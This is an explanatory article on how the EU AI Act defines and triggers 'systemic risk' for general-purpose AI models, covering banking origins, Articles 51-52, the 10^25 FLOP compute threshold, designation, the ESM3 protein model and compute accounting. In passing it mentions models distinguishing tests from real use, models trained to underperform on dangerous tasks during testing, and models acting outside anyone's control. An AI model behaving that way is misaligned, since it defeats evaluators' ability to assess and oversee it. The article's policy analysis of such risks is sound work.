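# Systemic risk from highly capable AI: mass disinformation and threats to public security as regulatory triggers

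## What do regulators mean by systemic risk from AI?

In AI regulation, systemic risk is the danger that a highly capable AI model will cause harm across a whole society or market. The European Union gave the term legal force in 2024 through the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms can build into many products. Companies that develop the most advanced of these models have extra duties, which apply because of what a model can do, even if no one has shown that it has caused harm. EU legislators had in mind harms that include damage to democratic processes, the spread of false content, and threats to public security, which in EU law means the security of a state, its institutions, its essential services and its population.

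The term is older than the technology. It comes from banking, where it had a narrower meaning.

### The origin in finance

In finance, a systemic risk is the possibility that one firm's failure spreads through the system. A bank that cannot pay its debts leaves other banks short of money. Those banks call in loans or sell assets to raise cash, prices fall, and firms that never dealt with the first bank also make losses. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces the concept's rise to the aftermath of the Great Depression and its entry into policy to the Lamfalussy Report of 1990, a central bank study of how banks net off payments to one another. The paper cites Kaufman and Scott, who define systemic risk as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". Schwarcz, writing around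 the crisis of 2008, emphasized the chain of losses that one event can set off across institutions or markets.

After that crisis, regulators identified the banks whose failure would do the most damage and held them to stricter rules. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, named the first group of "global systemically important banks" in November 2011, according to its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). The Bank for International Settlements' *Global systemically important banks*, a chapter of the international banking rules, lists the reasons for singling out a bank: size, interconnectedness, complexity, global scope and the lack of a substitute. Governments may feel unable to let such a bank fail, so part of the cost of its risks falls on everyone else and the bank has too little reason to be careful.

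Supervisors score large banks each year on thirteen indicators and list the highest scorers in tiers. A listed bank must hold a larger capital buffer, have extra resources to absorb losses, plan for its own orderly closure and meet higher risk-management standards (Financial Stability Board, 2025). The November 2026 list has 29 banks (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*). Only JPMorgan has the top buffer of 2.5%, while BNP Paribas's buffer rose from 1.5% to 2% and MUFG's fell from 1.5% to 1%. A bank can be listed without having failed or broken a rule. The extra buffers are meant to make failure less likely, according to *On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks*, a 2026 paper from the Bank for International Settlements.

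### What AI law kept and what it changed

EU legislators kept the two-tier design. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model (the company or body that develops it and places it on the market) has basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, test their models, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can designate models that fall outside the automatic test as having systemic risk. In its 2024 *General FAQ* on these rules, the Commission wrote that "a handful of companies" were then developing such models, though this could change.

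Banking supervisors list firms and grade them, whereas the AI Act classifies models, which are either in the class or outside it. The larger difference is in what triggers the classification. Interconnectedness depends on a bank's ties to other banks, but capability is a property of the model itself, and a developer can measure it, at least roughly, before any customer uses the model.

Hacker and colleagues consider this a mistake. Research on systemic risk in finance, they argue, looks at how components interact, and a definition built on the abilities of one model throws that away. They describe four ways in which AI could produce systemic harm in something closer to the older sense:

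- One model sits underneath hundreds of products, so that a single flaw distorts hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time.
- Several models with similar training data fail together.
- A social media platform amplifies what a model produces.
- Public bodies or banks build a model's errors into their decisions.

In all four cases, much of the danger comes from how people have connected the model to other things, and a mediocre model may do as much damage as a highly capable one.

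The criticism is hard to answer as an account of where the term comes from, but it is weaker against the law's choice of trigger, at least for some harms. A group that wants help with a biological weapon needs one sufficiently capable model and no network of dependent institutions, so capability is a sensible trigger for that danger. Disinformation does nothing until it reaches people, so the financial idea of spread fits better there. The Act's definition keeps a trace of that idea by also requiring that the harm can spread along the value chain, the line of firms that build on a model. Hacker and colleagues accept that a legislator may limit the heaviest duties to certain models for practical reasons, but they object that the Act presents this limit as part of what systemic risk is.

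### Two meanings of "systemic"

A second widely used meaning is nearly the reverse of the EU's. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on advanced AI, with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. In this scheme, systemic risks arise from widespread deployment, as AI changes people's behaviour, organisations or social structures, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". The two examples are effects on the labour market and the weakening of human autonomy, for instance when people who rely on AI tools lose practice in critical thinking. Bengio, Clare and colleagues note that the AI Act uses the term differently.

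A state agency might use an advanced model to write posts for thousands of fake accounts before a foreign election. Under the AI Act, this counts as a systemic risk. Recital 110, one of the explanatory statements at the front of the Act, lists negative effects on democratic processes and public security, as well as the dissemination of false content. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, a literature review, quotes the passage in full and uses it as the starting point for its search terms. Bengio and colleagues classify such a campaign as malicious use, because someone set out to do harm, and cover it in their chapter on influence and manipulation.

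| Case | EU AI Act | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A state runs a disinformation campaign with an advanced model | Systemic risk | Malicious use |
| A model makes it easier to develop a chemical or biological weapon | Systemic risk | Malicious use |
| A model acts outside anyone's control | Systemic risk | Malfunction |
| Demand for early-career writers falls as firms adopt AI | Not among the Commission's examples | Systemic risk |

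EU legislators focused on which models could cause large-scale harm, whoever or whatever triggers it, while Bengio and colleagues classified risks by how the harm comes about. The two schemes can overlap. Sustained manipulative content might erode public trust in information generally, an effect that Bengio and colleagues describe as occurring "at a systemic level" even though they classify manipulation as misuse. Their chapter on systemic risks discusses jobs and companion chatbots rather than election interference. From here on, "systemic risk" has the EU meaning unless stated otherwise.

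### Models, capabilities and false content

An AI model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. An AI system is a finished product that contains one or more models, along with parts such as a chat window and content filters. The same model can be used in a tutoring app, a customer-service assistant and a tool for writing campaign leaflets. The AI Act regulates both models and systems. Its "high-risk" rules apply to systems and depend on the use, for example in recruitment or policing. Its systemic-risk rules apply to the model whatever its eventual use, and so, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) observes, they address widespread effects before any specific deployment. Hacker and colleagues report a difficulty raised in earlier legal scholarship, which is that these duties attach to the model even though many harms appear only in the product.

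Regulators also distinguish a model's capability, meaning how well it performs a task, from its propensity, meaning how often it shows a behaviour such as inventing facts. Capability can rise while propensity falls. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chelli and colleagues that found invented content in 40% of cases for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and in 29% for its more capable successor, GPT-4. A stronger model that errs less often may still mislead more people, because its remaining errors sound more convincing. A developer can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, which lowers its propensity to comply but may leave the underlying capability unchanged.

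Misinformation and disinformation differ mainly in intent. Misinformation is false or misleading content that someone passes on without meaning to deceive, while disinformation is the same content spread in order to deceive. A chatbot that gives a voter the wrong polling date by mistake produces misinformation, but a party worker who deliberately has it write a thousand messages with the wrong date produces disinformation, though the sentences could be identical. Tests on a model can therefore show regulators how well it writes persuasive falsehoods, but not whether the people using it intend to deceive.

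Bengio and colleagues define manipulation as changing someone's beliefs or behaviour to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding. Manipulation can therefore rely on accurate facts, selectively presented. Persuasion is a wider term that includes honest argument, and they acknowledge that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends. An influence operation is an organised and usually covert effort to shift opinion or behaviour in a target population. It may use disinformation, true but selective stories, or fake accounts that post nothing false but misrepresent who runs them.

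### Four kinds of trigger, and the price of acting early

Legislators who want to impose duties in advance need a test that separates a few models from all the others, and there are four main kinds. A training-compute trigger applies when the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), passes a set total, which is 10^25 in the AI Act. A capability trigger applies when a model reaches a stated level in tests, for example at finding security flaws in software. A reach trigger depends on the number of users. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, uses one for its strictest duties, which start at 45 million users a month. A harm trigger depends on how much damage a model could cause, measured for example in deaths or money.

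Compute and reach are proxies that are easy to measure but only loosely connected to danger. Hacker and colleagues point out that a compute threshold can miss a small AI system deep inside critical infrastructure and catch a very large model that society hardly relies on. Tests measure danger more directly, but they can mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous ability. Legislators care most about the amount of harm, which people can only estimate before the event.

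The case for acting before harm occurs rests on timing. AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes much longer to collect, so a government that waits for proof may not act until a disaster has happened. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Some steps also cannot be reversed. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, nobody can recall the copies. In 2025 several developers knew of no attack involving their new models but still released them with additional safeguards, because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

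The drawback is that the extra duties also fall on some models that would never have harmed anyone. Their providers still pay for the tests and paperwork and may have to delay release, which deprives users of the model's benefits in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues add that early rules can entrench measures that do not work. If a regulated model causes no disaster, it is hard to tell whether the safeguards prevented one or the model was never dangerous. Legislators can limit the burden by setting a high threshold, which spares small companies and lets a regulator concentrate on a few developers, but also misses more of the dangerous models.

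How much of that burden to accept depends on the harm. One successful biological attack could kill a great many people, so even a small reduction in its probability may justify a lot of testing that finds nothing. The trade-off is less clear for mass manipulation. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, found real-world uses of AI to manipulate people "documented but not yet widespread". They warn that measures against manipulation are likely to also restrict useful educational and commercial applications.

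## When does EU law treat a model as posing systemic risk?

Article 3 of the AI Act defines systemic risk in broad terms, and Articles 51 and 52 set out how models are classified as posing it, mostly by a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute. EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, a simplification package published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). They changed many of the rules for high-risk systems but left Articles 51 and 52 and the definitions they depend on unchanged.

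### The definition, element by element

The definition of systemic risk is one long sentence in point 65 of the Act's list of terms, which is on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. It has three elements:

- The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models.
- It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
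- It must be able to spread at scale across the value chain.

The negative effects may be "actual or reasonably foreseeable".

"Specific" is the hardest word to interpret, and Hacker and colleagues consider three readings. If it refers to whole categories of risk, such as disinformation or cyberattacks, very little qualifies, because older models can also write false news stories and help with hacking. If a risk only has to come from something that advanced models can do, even if weaker models can do it too, almost any risk qualifies, because ordinary text generation is enough. On the third reading, a risk is specific to the most advanced models if they make it significantly greater than weaker models do, considering the probability and severity of harm together.

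Hacker and colleagues would prefer a more open definition, but they conclude that the reading about degree is correct. It fits the Act's general definition of risk and Recital 110, under which systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities. The broadest reading is hard to reconcile with Article 51, which links high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, because text generation in general needs neither.

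On this reading, disinformation could stop counting as a systemic risk even as it becomes more dangerous. Suppose a new model writes false stories that persuade many more readers than those of any earlier model. The added danger is specific to advanced models, so the first element is satisfied. Two years later, free models write equally persuasive stories. More people can now run such a campaign and the danger to elections has probably grown, but the most advanced models no longer add much to it. Under Hacker and colleagues' analysis, a risk that is roughly equal in advanced and ordinary models is not systemic, even if it is high. Whether mass manipulation meets the definition therefore depends partly on whether persuasive power keeps rising with general capability.

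The definition refers to the Union market because EU legislators based the Act on their power to harmonise national rules for the single market. On a narrow, commercial reading, a false story that swung an election would count only if it also had a significant economic effect. Hacker and colleagues argue for a wider reading, in which the market is a space constructed by EU law and founded partly on fundamental rights, but they concede that the wording allows either reading. Recital 110 supports the wider one by listing harm to democratic processes among the examples of systemic risk, although a recital can only guide the interpretation of an article and is not binding.

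The value-chain element describes vertical spread, from the model into other companies' products. Hacker and colleagues contrast this with the Digital Services Act, which deals with horizontal spread among a platform's users. A flaw in a model that thousands of companies use for customer service clearly spreads vertically, whereas a covert campaign whose operators write their posts in the provider's own chatbot spreads mostly from reader to reader. But the definition requires only that the risk "can be" propagated, so a model that outside developers can build into their own writing tools would probably meet that test, however a particular campaign spread.

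### Capability relative to the best models

Point 64 defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". A model therefore qualifies by comparison with other models, not by reaching a fixed level of ability, and how dangerous a qualifying model is depends on how dangerous the most advanced models are. The best models would meet the definition even if every model were harmless, and a dangerous model would fall outside it if it were well behind the leaders.

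A relative definition adjusts as models improve, without new legislation. A fixed score on a test from 2024 would in time have covered small and cheap models unless someone kept raising it. However, the relative definition does not specify how many models count as "the most advanced", how close another model must come to match them, or how to treat a model that leads in one field, such as programming, and is mediocre in the rest.

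### How a model enters the class

Articles 51 and 52 apply only to general-purpose AI models. Article 3(63) defines these as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A model outside the definition cannot have systemic risk in the Act's sense, however dangerous it is.

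For models that pass, the text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, consolidated as of 27 July 2026, sets out two main routes into the class. The first is a finding that the model has high-impact capabilities, based on "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The article does not name a benchmark or set a score, so a provider or regulator relying on this route alone would have to decide which tests to use and what result amounts to matching the frontier.

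The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if the total compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so nobody has to run a test first. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, this total includes the main training run and other activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as generating synthetic training data and fine-tuning. The recital describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and 10^25 as an initial threshold, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve.

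The Commission can adjust the threshold itself through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. Article 51 obliges it to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Under Recital 111, the thresholds should strongly predict a model's generality, capabilities and associated risk, and may take into account other factors, such as the number of people the model may affect. Two years after the Act entered into force, the threshold in the consolidated text was still 10^25.

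The other main route is designation by the Commission, for models whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, which advises it on general-purpose AI. Under Article 90, as adopted in 2024, the panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51, and it must set out the facts and its reasons. The Commission does not have to act on the alert. According to an early August notice, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the panel had 60 independent experts and had only recently held its first meeting.

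For a designation, the Commission applies the criteria in Annex XIII. As adopted in 2024, the annex lists seven:

- the number of parameters, or weights
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute, or an indication of it such as the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training
- the types of input and output, including specialised ones such as biological sequences
- results in benchmarks and evaluations, taking account of how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use
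- high impact on the internal market because of reach, which the Act presumes once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU
- the number of registered end users

Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" of these criteria, so no single one is automatically sufficient. But in its answers to common questions about the Act, the European Commission writes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. This matters for agents, AI products that carry out a series of actions with little supervision. A model trained on less than 10^25 FLOP might be mediocre at answering questions but able to operate other software for hours, and the compute threshold would not cover it.

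The two criteria about users could cover a popular model that is no longer at the frontier, which would be useful against disinformation. Recital 111 seems to allow this, since it describes a model as presenting systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if its reach gives it a significant impact on the internal market. The definition in Article 3 is stricter, because even a risk that arises from reach must be specific to high-impact capabilities. If the Commission designated a mediocre model for its popularity alone, the provider could argue in court that the risk did not meet the definition, and a binding article would prevail over a recital. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research arm, published six reports in October 2025 whose subjects included reach, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

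### Notice, rebuttal and reassessment

A provider has to tell the Commission if its model has high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives a deadline of two weeks after the model meets the requirement or "it becomes known that it will be met". If a company settles on a four-month training run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, it already knows that the model will cross the threshold, so the two weeks can run out before the model exists. If the company stays silent and the Commission finds out, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk.

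With its notice, the company can submit substantiated arguments that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model counts as one with systemic risk. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not suspend the company's duties while it waits.

Article 51 seems to make high capability enough on its own for a model to be classified as posing systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues argue that the model must also present a risk that meets the definition in Article 3, because otherwise a leading model with near-perfect safeguards would qualify even if it posed no systemic risk. The provider's right of rebuttal supports their reading, since it would be pointless if capability alone were enough. But the burden of proof falls on the provider, not the Commission,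 so without a rebuttal a model is classified as posing systemic risk as soon as it meets the capability condition. A rebuttal based on safeguards would also be weak if users could remove them, as they usually can once a developer has published the model's weights.

Providers of models that the Commission has designated under Annex XIII have a separate way to seek removal of the designation. From six months after the decision, they can ask for a reassessment if they have objective, detailed and new reasons. The Commission must consider the request but can decline to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again.

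The Commission must also ensure that a list of models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and other confidential information. When it announced the start of enforcement in August 2026, it did not name any designated model or mention such a list. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission's explanation for companies, names no designated model either. It reports that the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI for the Commission, has been receiving information from providers and discussing compliance with them since 2025. Providers must meet their obligations whether or not a model is on a public list, so the list matters more to outsiders. Without it, a company that builds on a model, or a researcher who wants to check how a provider has assessed election risks, has to infer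 the model's status from estimates of its training compute or from what the provider chooses to disclose.

### ESM3 and the meaning of "general-purpose"

The designation route looks well suited to a specialised model that is dangerous but was trained with relatively little compute. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines one candidate, EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 family of protein-design models. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. Researchers can use it to screen thousands of variants on a computer before making any in a laboratory. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download for research, while the two larger ones are available only through the company's service, which has safety filters.

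Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, learning from tests, building and weaponisation. An attacker has to complete every step, so modest help at several of them can compound. If the steps were independent and a tool raised the chance of success at four of them by a quarter each, the chance of completing all seven would be about 2.4 times as high. This calculation is not evidence that ESM3 provides such help. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and based on the model's documentation rather than experiments. They also cite Peppin and colleagues (2025), who consider today's biological tools unlikely to increase real-world risk.

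The paper makes a legal case for designating ESM3 as a model with systemic risk. The Commission may designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, and Recital 110 includes lower barriers to weapons development among the systemic risks. The weak point in this case is that Article 51 applies to general-purpose AI models, and ESM3 works only with proteins.

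The Act gives some support for calling ESM3 general-purpose anyway. Under Recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (without human labels), should count as displaying significant generality. ESM3 meets that description. It can also generate new sequences, predict structures and annotate functions, though the Act does not specify whether tasks within one science are distinct enough. The examples in Recital 99 weigh against the classification because they involve text, audio, images and video.

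The Commission's 2025 guidelines make it harder to argue for designating ESM3 as a model with systemic risk. Qureshi and colleagues report that the indicative test for a general-purpose model is whether it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, as text or speech, or produce images or video from text. The Commission chose these abilities because models can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and in its view nothing else gives a model such a wide range. It lists models of chess, weather and physical systems as examples that fall outside the definition. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission would have to depart from its own published approach to designate ESM3.

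ESM3's compute may also count against classifying it as a general-purpose model. Qureshi and colleagues report 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP for the smallest version, which would put it above the 10^23 threshold. But they also report that this version has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens, the small pieces into which training data is divided. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP from those figures, roughly a fifteenth of the threshold. The higher number is closer to what one would expect for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If it does belong to the largest version, then the smallest, which anyone can download, fails both parts of the indicative test, and the case for its generality rests mainly on Recital 98.

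The reference to biological sequences in Annex XIII does not solve this problem, because the annex only helps decide which general-purpose models have systemic risk. A language model that can also read and write genetic sequences would easily fit the annex's criteria. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. They propose that the Commission interpret "generality" more broadly and designate the model, preferably while revising its guidelines, for instance to add a test for generality within a single field. A more durable solution would be to amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, general-purpose or not, but that requires new legislation. They also suggest adding biological models to the EU's export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, which would not stop misuse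 inside the EU.

### When rivals improve

High-impact capabilities are judged relative to the most advanced models, so a model could leave the class without changing. Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem". Once an older model no longer matches the most advanced ones, its provider escapes the extra duties, even though the same customers still use it for the same purposes. Hacker and colleagues add that when progress slows and many models perform about equally well, it becomes unclear which are the most advanced.

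The objection is sound as a criticism of the definition, but the compute presumption limits its practical effect. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 is still above the threshold, however far it has fallen behind newer models. Article 52 lets a provider rebut the presumption when it first notifies the Commission, but provides for reassessment only where the Commission has designated a model under Annex XIII. The provider of an outdated model might argue in court that the presumption no longer holds, but the Act has no procedure for such a case.

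Designated models are more exposed to the problem because their classification depends on equivalence to the frontier. After six months, a provider could cite stronger rivals as a new reason for reassessment. Raising the compute threshold would have a broader effect. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, a model that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP would immediately lose the presumption, even though its users and abilities had not changed. The Commission would then have to show high-impact capabilities in some other way or designate the model individually.

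One defence of the relative definition is that legislators meant to cover only a small group of developers, the "handful of companies" in the Commission's 2024 description, and not every dangerous model. A relative definition keeps that group small as the technology spreads. This explains why the bar is high, but not why a model that once met it should no longer be covered while its risk is the same. A better defence is that rules for an older model prevent little harm once people can get the same help elsewhere. Someone who wants to write malicious software will switch to an unregulated model of equal ability. This holds for misuse by determined attackers, provided such alternatives are available, but it is less convincing for harms that depend on reach, because an older model inside thousands of products may affect far more people than a newer one with few customers.

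Hacker and colleagues propose that the law define systemic risk without reference to the most advanced models, then state openly which providers have the extra duties, based on criteria such as a minimum amount of compute, a benchmark score, a release date or company size. The Digital Services Act already works somewhat like this, since a platform above its user threshold keeps its duties even if a rival has twice as many users. A fixed capability level would likewise keep an AI model covered when more capable ones appeared. It would also cover more models every year as cheaper ones reached that level, eventually including small companies' models that fall below the present threshold.

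## How is training compute counted, and how well does it stand for capability?

The AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP works only if developers can count the operations in a training run and the total is a reasonable guide to what the model can do. Developers can count the operations in a conventional training run fairly easily, and can do so in advance. The total is a rougher guide to capability, and newer training methods have made it less reliable.

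### The formula

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text and adjusting its parameters to reduce its errors. The usual estimate of the compute this takes is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in training. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, derive the 6 from two passes through the model. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. In the backward pass, the training software works out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. That adds four.

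Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. The formula leaves out some of the computation a model uses to relate distant parts of a long text. Erben and colleagues compared it with a detailed calculation for Llama, which gave 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, only about 6% higher.

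DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model also from 2024, is a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. If all its parameters had been active, the same formula would have given about 6 × 10^25, well above the threshold. Two models of similar size and with similar amounts of training data can therefore fall on opposite sides of it because of their architecture.

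Outsiders can do this calculation only if they know both the parameter count and the token count. Mistral Large 4, a French model released in October 2026, has 49 billion active parameters, so it would cross the threshold after training on about 34 trillion tokens. That is plausible, since the Commission's worked examples include two small models trained on 36 trillion. But unless Mistral publishes the token count, outsiders cannot use the formula to tell whether the model crosses the threshold.

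In the second method, a developer multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reached, which Erben and colleagues put at 20% to 60% for language models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of peak, they would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This method counts everything that runs on the chips, including steps the formula leaves out, but it cannot separate one training technique from another. Across 23 models for which developers had disclosed enough detail, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. An error of that size matters little for a model far from the threshold but could put one close to it on the wrong side.

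### What the Commission counts

The Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets this. The general rule is that providers should include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines then settle some of the harder cases:

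| Counts towards the total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| All training that changes the model's parameters, including later stages such as fine-tuning | Tests of the finished model, including attempts to make it misbehave |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Training a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from |
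| Generating synthetic samples that the developer then discards in favour of better ones | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

Synthetic data is the most important addition to the simple formula. If a developer has a model write 100 solutions to a problem and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all 100 to find those ten. Generating data can take far more compute than training on it. Erben and colleagues give the extreme case of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11, so counting only the training step would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

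The Commission did not follow all of the experts' advice. Erben and colleagues would have left out most synthetic data, because a developer can reuse it to train other models and an auditor can hardly tell where it came from, though they acknowledged that Recital 111 says to count it. They also wanted providers to report two estimates, one by formula and one by hardware, and to use the geometric mean. Under the guidelines, a provider may choose its method as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A company that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP could be acting in good faith even if the true figure was 1.04 × 10^25. Providers must also keep monitoring their compute during and after training, in case the total crosses the threshold.

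The Commission set its indicative figure for a general-purpose model at 10^23 FLOP by looking at widely used models with around a billion parameters. The eight examples in the annex range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The consultation draft proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that its smallest examples were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profit groups had trained them only for research.

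Evidence of what a model can do can override the 10^23 FLOP test. A speech-transcription model that took 10^24 FLOP to train passes both parts of the test, since it generates text, but the Commission would not treat it as general-purpose if transcription were all it did well. A model below 10^23 can also qualify if it is exceptionally versatile. The threshold still covers many developers. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, a news article on the guidelines, reported that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks training runs, had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 and another 126 that might be.

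### Who answers for a modified model?

Developers often start from someone else's model. A company may download Llama, train it further on legal documents and sell the result. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes the provider of a new model, so the European Commission proposed an indicative rule that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original had systemic risk, the modified model counts as having it too, and the company that modified it must notify the Commission and meet the duties for such models.

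For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the threshold for a new model. If the company cannot determine or estimate the original compute, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as was used to train DeepSeek-V3. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications were likely to reach these levels and said the rule was mainly meant for the future.

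The limit is set as a share of the original model's training compute because the same additional data takes more compute to process in a larger model. A fixed limit would affect companies that modify large models sooner than those that modify small ones, even if both made comparable changes. But the Commission also assumed that compute is a fair measure of how much a modification changes a model, which is doubtful. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes institutions fine-tuning downloadable models and quickly making material changes to their capabilities, with modest data and far less than a third of the original compute. On the other hand, small modifications often do little. Erben and colleagues estimate that one stage of training for Tülu 405B, a version of Llama, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or about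 1/25,000 of the one-third limit. That stage taught the model to prefer helpful answers and improved average test scores only slightly.

A company could therefore adapt a downloaded model for political messaging or for finding software flaws without becoming responsible for it under the systemic-risk rules. The original provider must still assess the risks of its own model. However, the Commission justified the one-third rule by arguing that an original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects of very large modifications, and it may not be able to foresee the effects of a small modification with a narrow purpose either.

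The rule may also leave a gap just below the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another company modifies it using 2 × 10^24 more. Together they have used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. But the first developer's model is still below it, and the second company has added less than a third of the original compute, so the indicative rule does not make the second company a provider. If neither company notifies the Commission, the Commission would have to show that the change was significant enough to make the second company a provider, or designate the model itself.

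When a provider keeps training its own model, each later round of training adds to the total, because the Commission treats everything from the start of the main training run onwards as part of a single model's lifecycle. A model that launches below the threshold can therefore cross it through updates.

### The case for compute as a first filter

The advantage of compute over capability tests is that developers know the approximate figure before there is a model to test. A large training run costs so much that they plan it in detail. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer is reasonably certain one to three weeks before the main run begins that the model will exceed the threshold. A regulator can use that time to prepare its assessment.

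Compute also predicts general ability fairly well. By training models of many sizes, researchers found that errors in predicting text fall steadily as compute rises, a pattern described by scaling laws. Erben and colleagues cite an analysis of 231 language models in which those with more training compute made smaller errors. They also find that compute predicts average performance across many tasks, but is a poor guide to performance on any single one. Compute therefore suits a law aimed at the most advanced models in general, but is less helpful to a regulator worried about one ability, such as writing persuasive falsehoods.

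The third argument is that compute is hard to game. Test scores are easier to manipulate because a developer can train a model to do badly on a dangerous task during testing. A developer that cuts compute to stay under the threshold will usually end up with a weaker model. Erben and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Heim and Koessler, add that outsiders can check how much compute was used without seeing the model. A cloud company knows roughly how many chips a customer used and for how long. But Erben and colleagues acknowledge that regulators may lack the legal power to demand such records, and that cloud companies may resist sharing clients' information.

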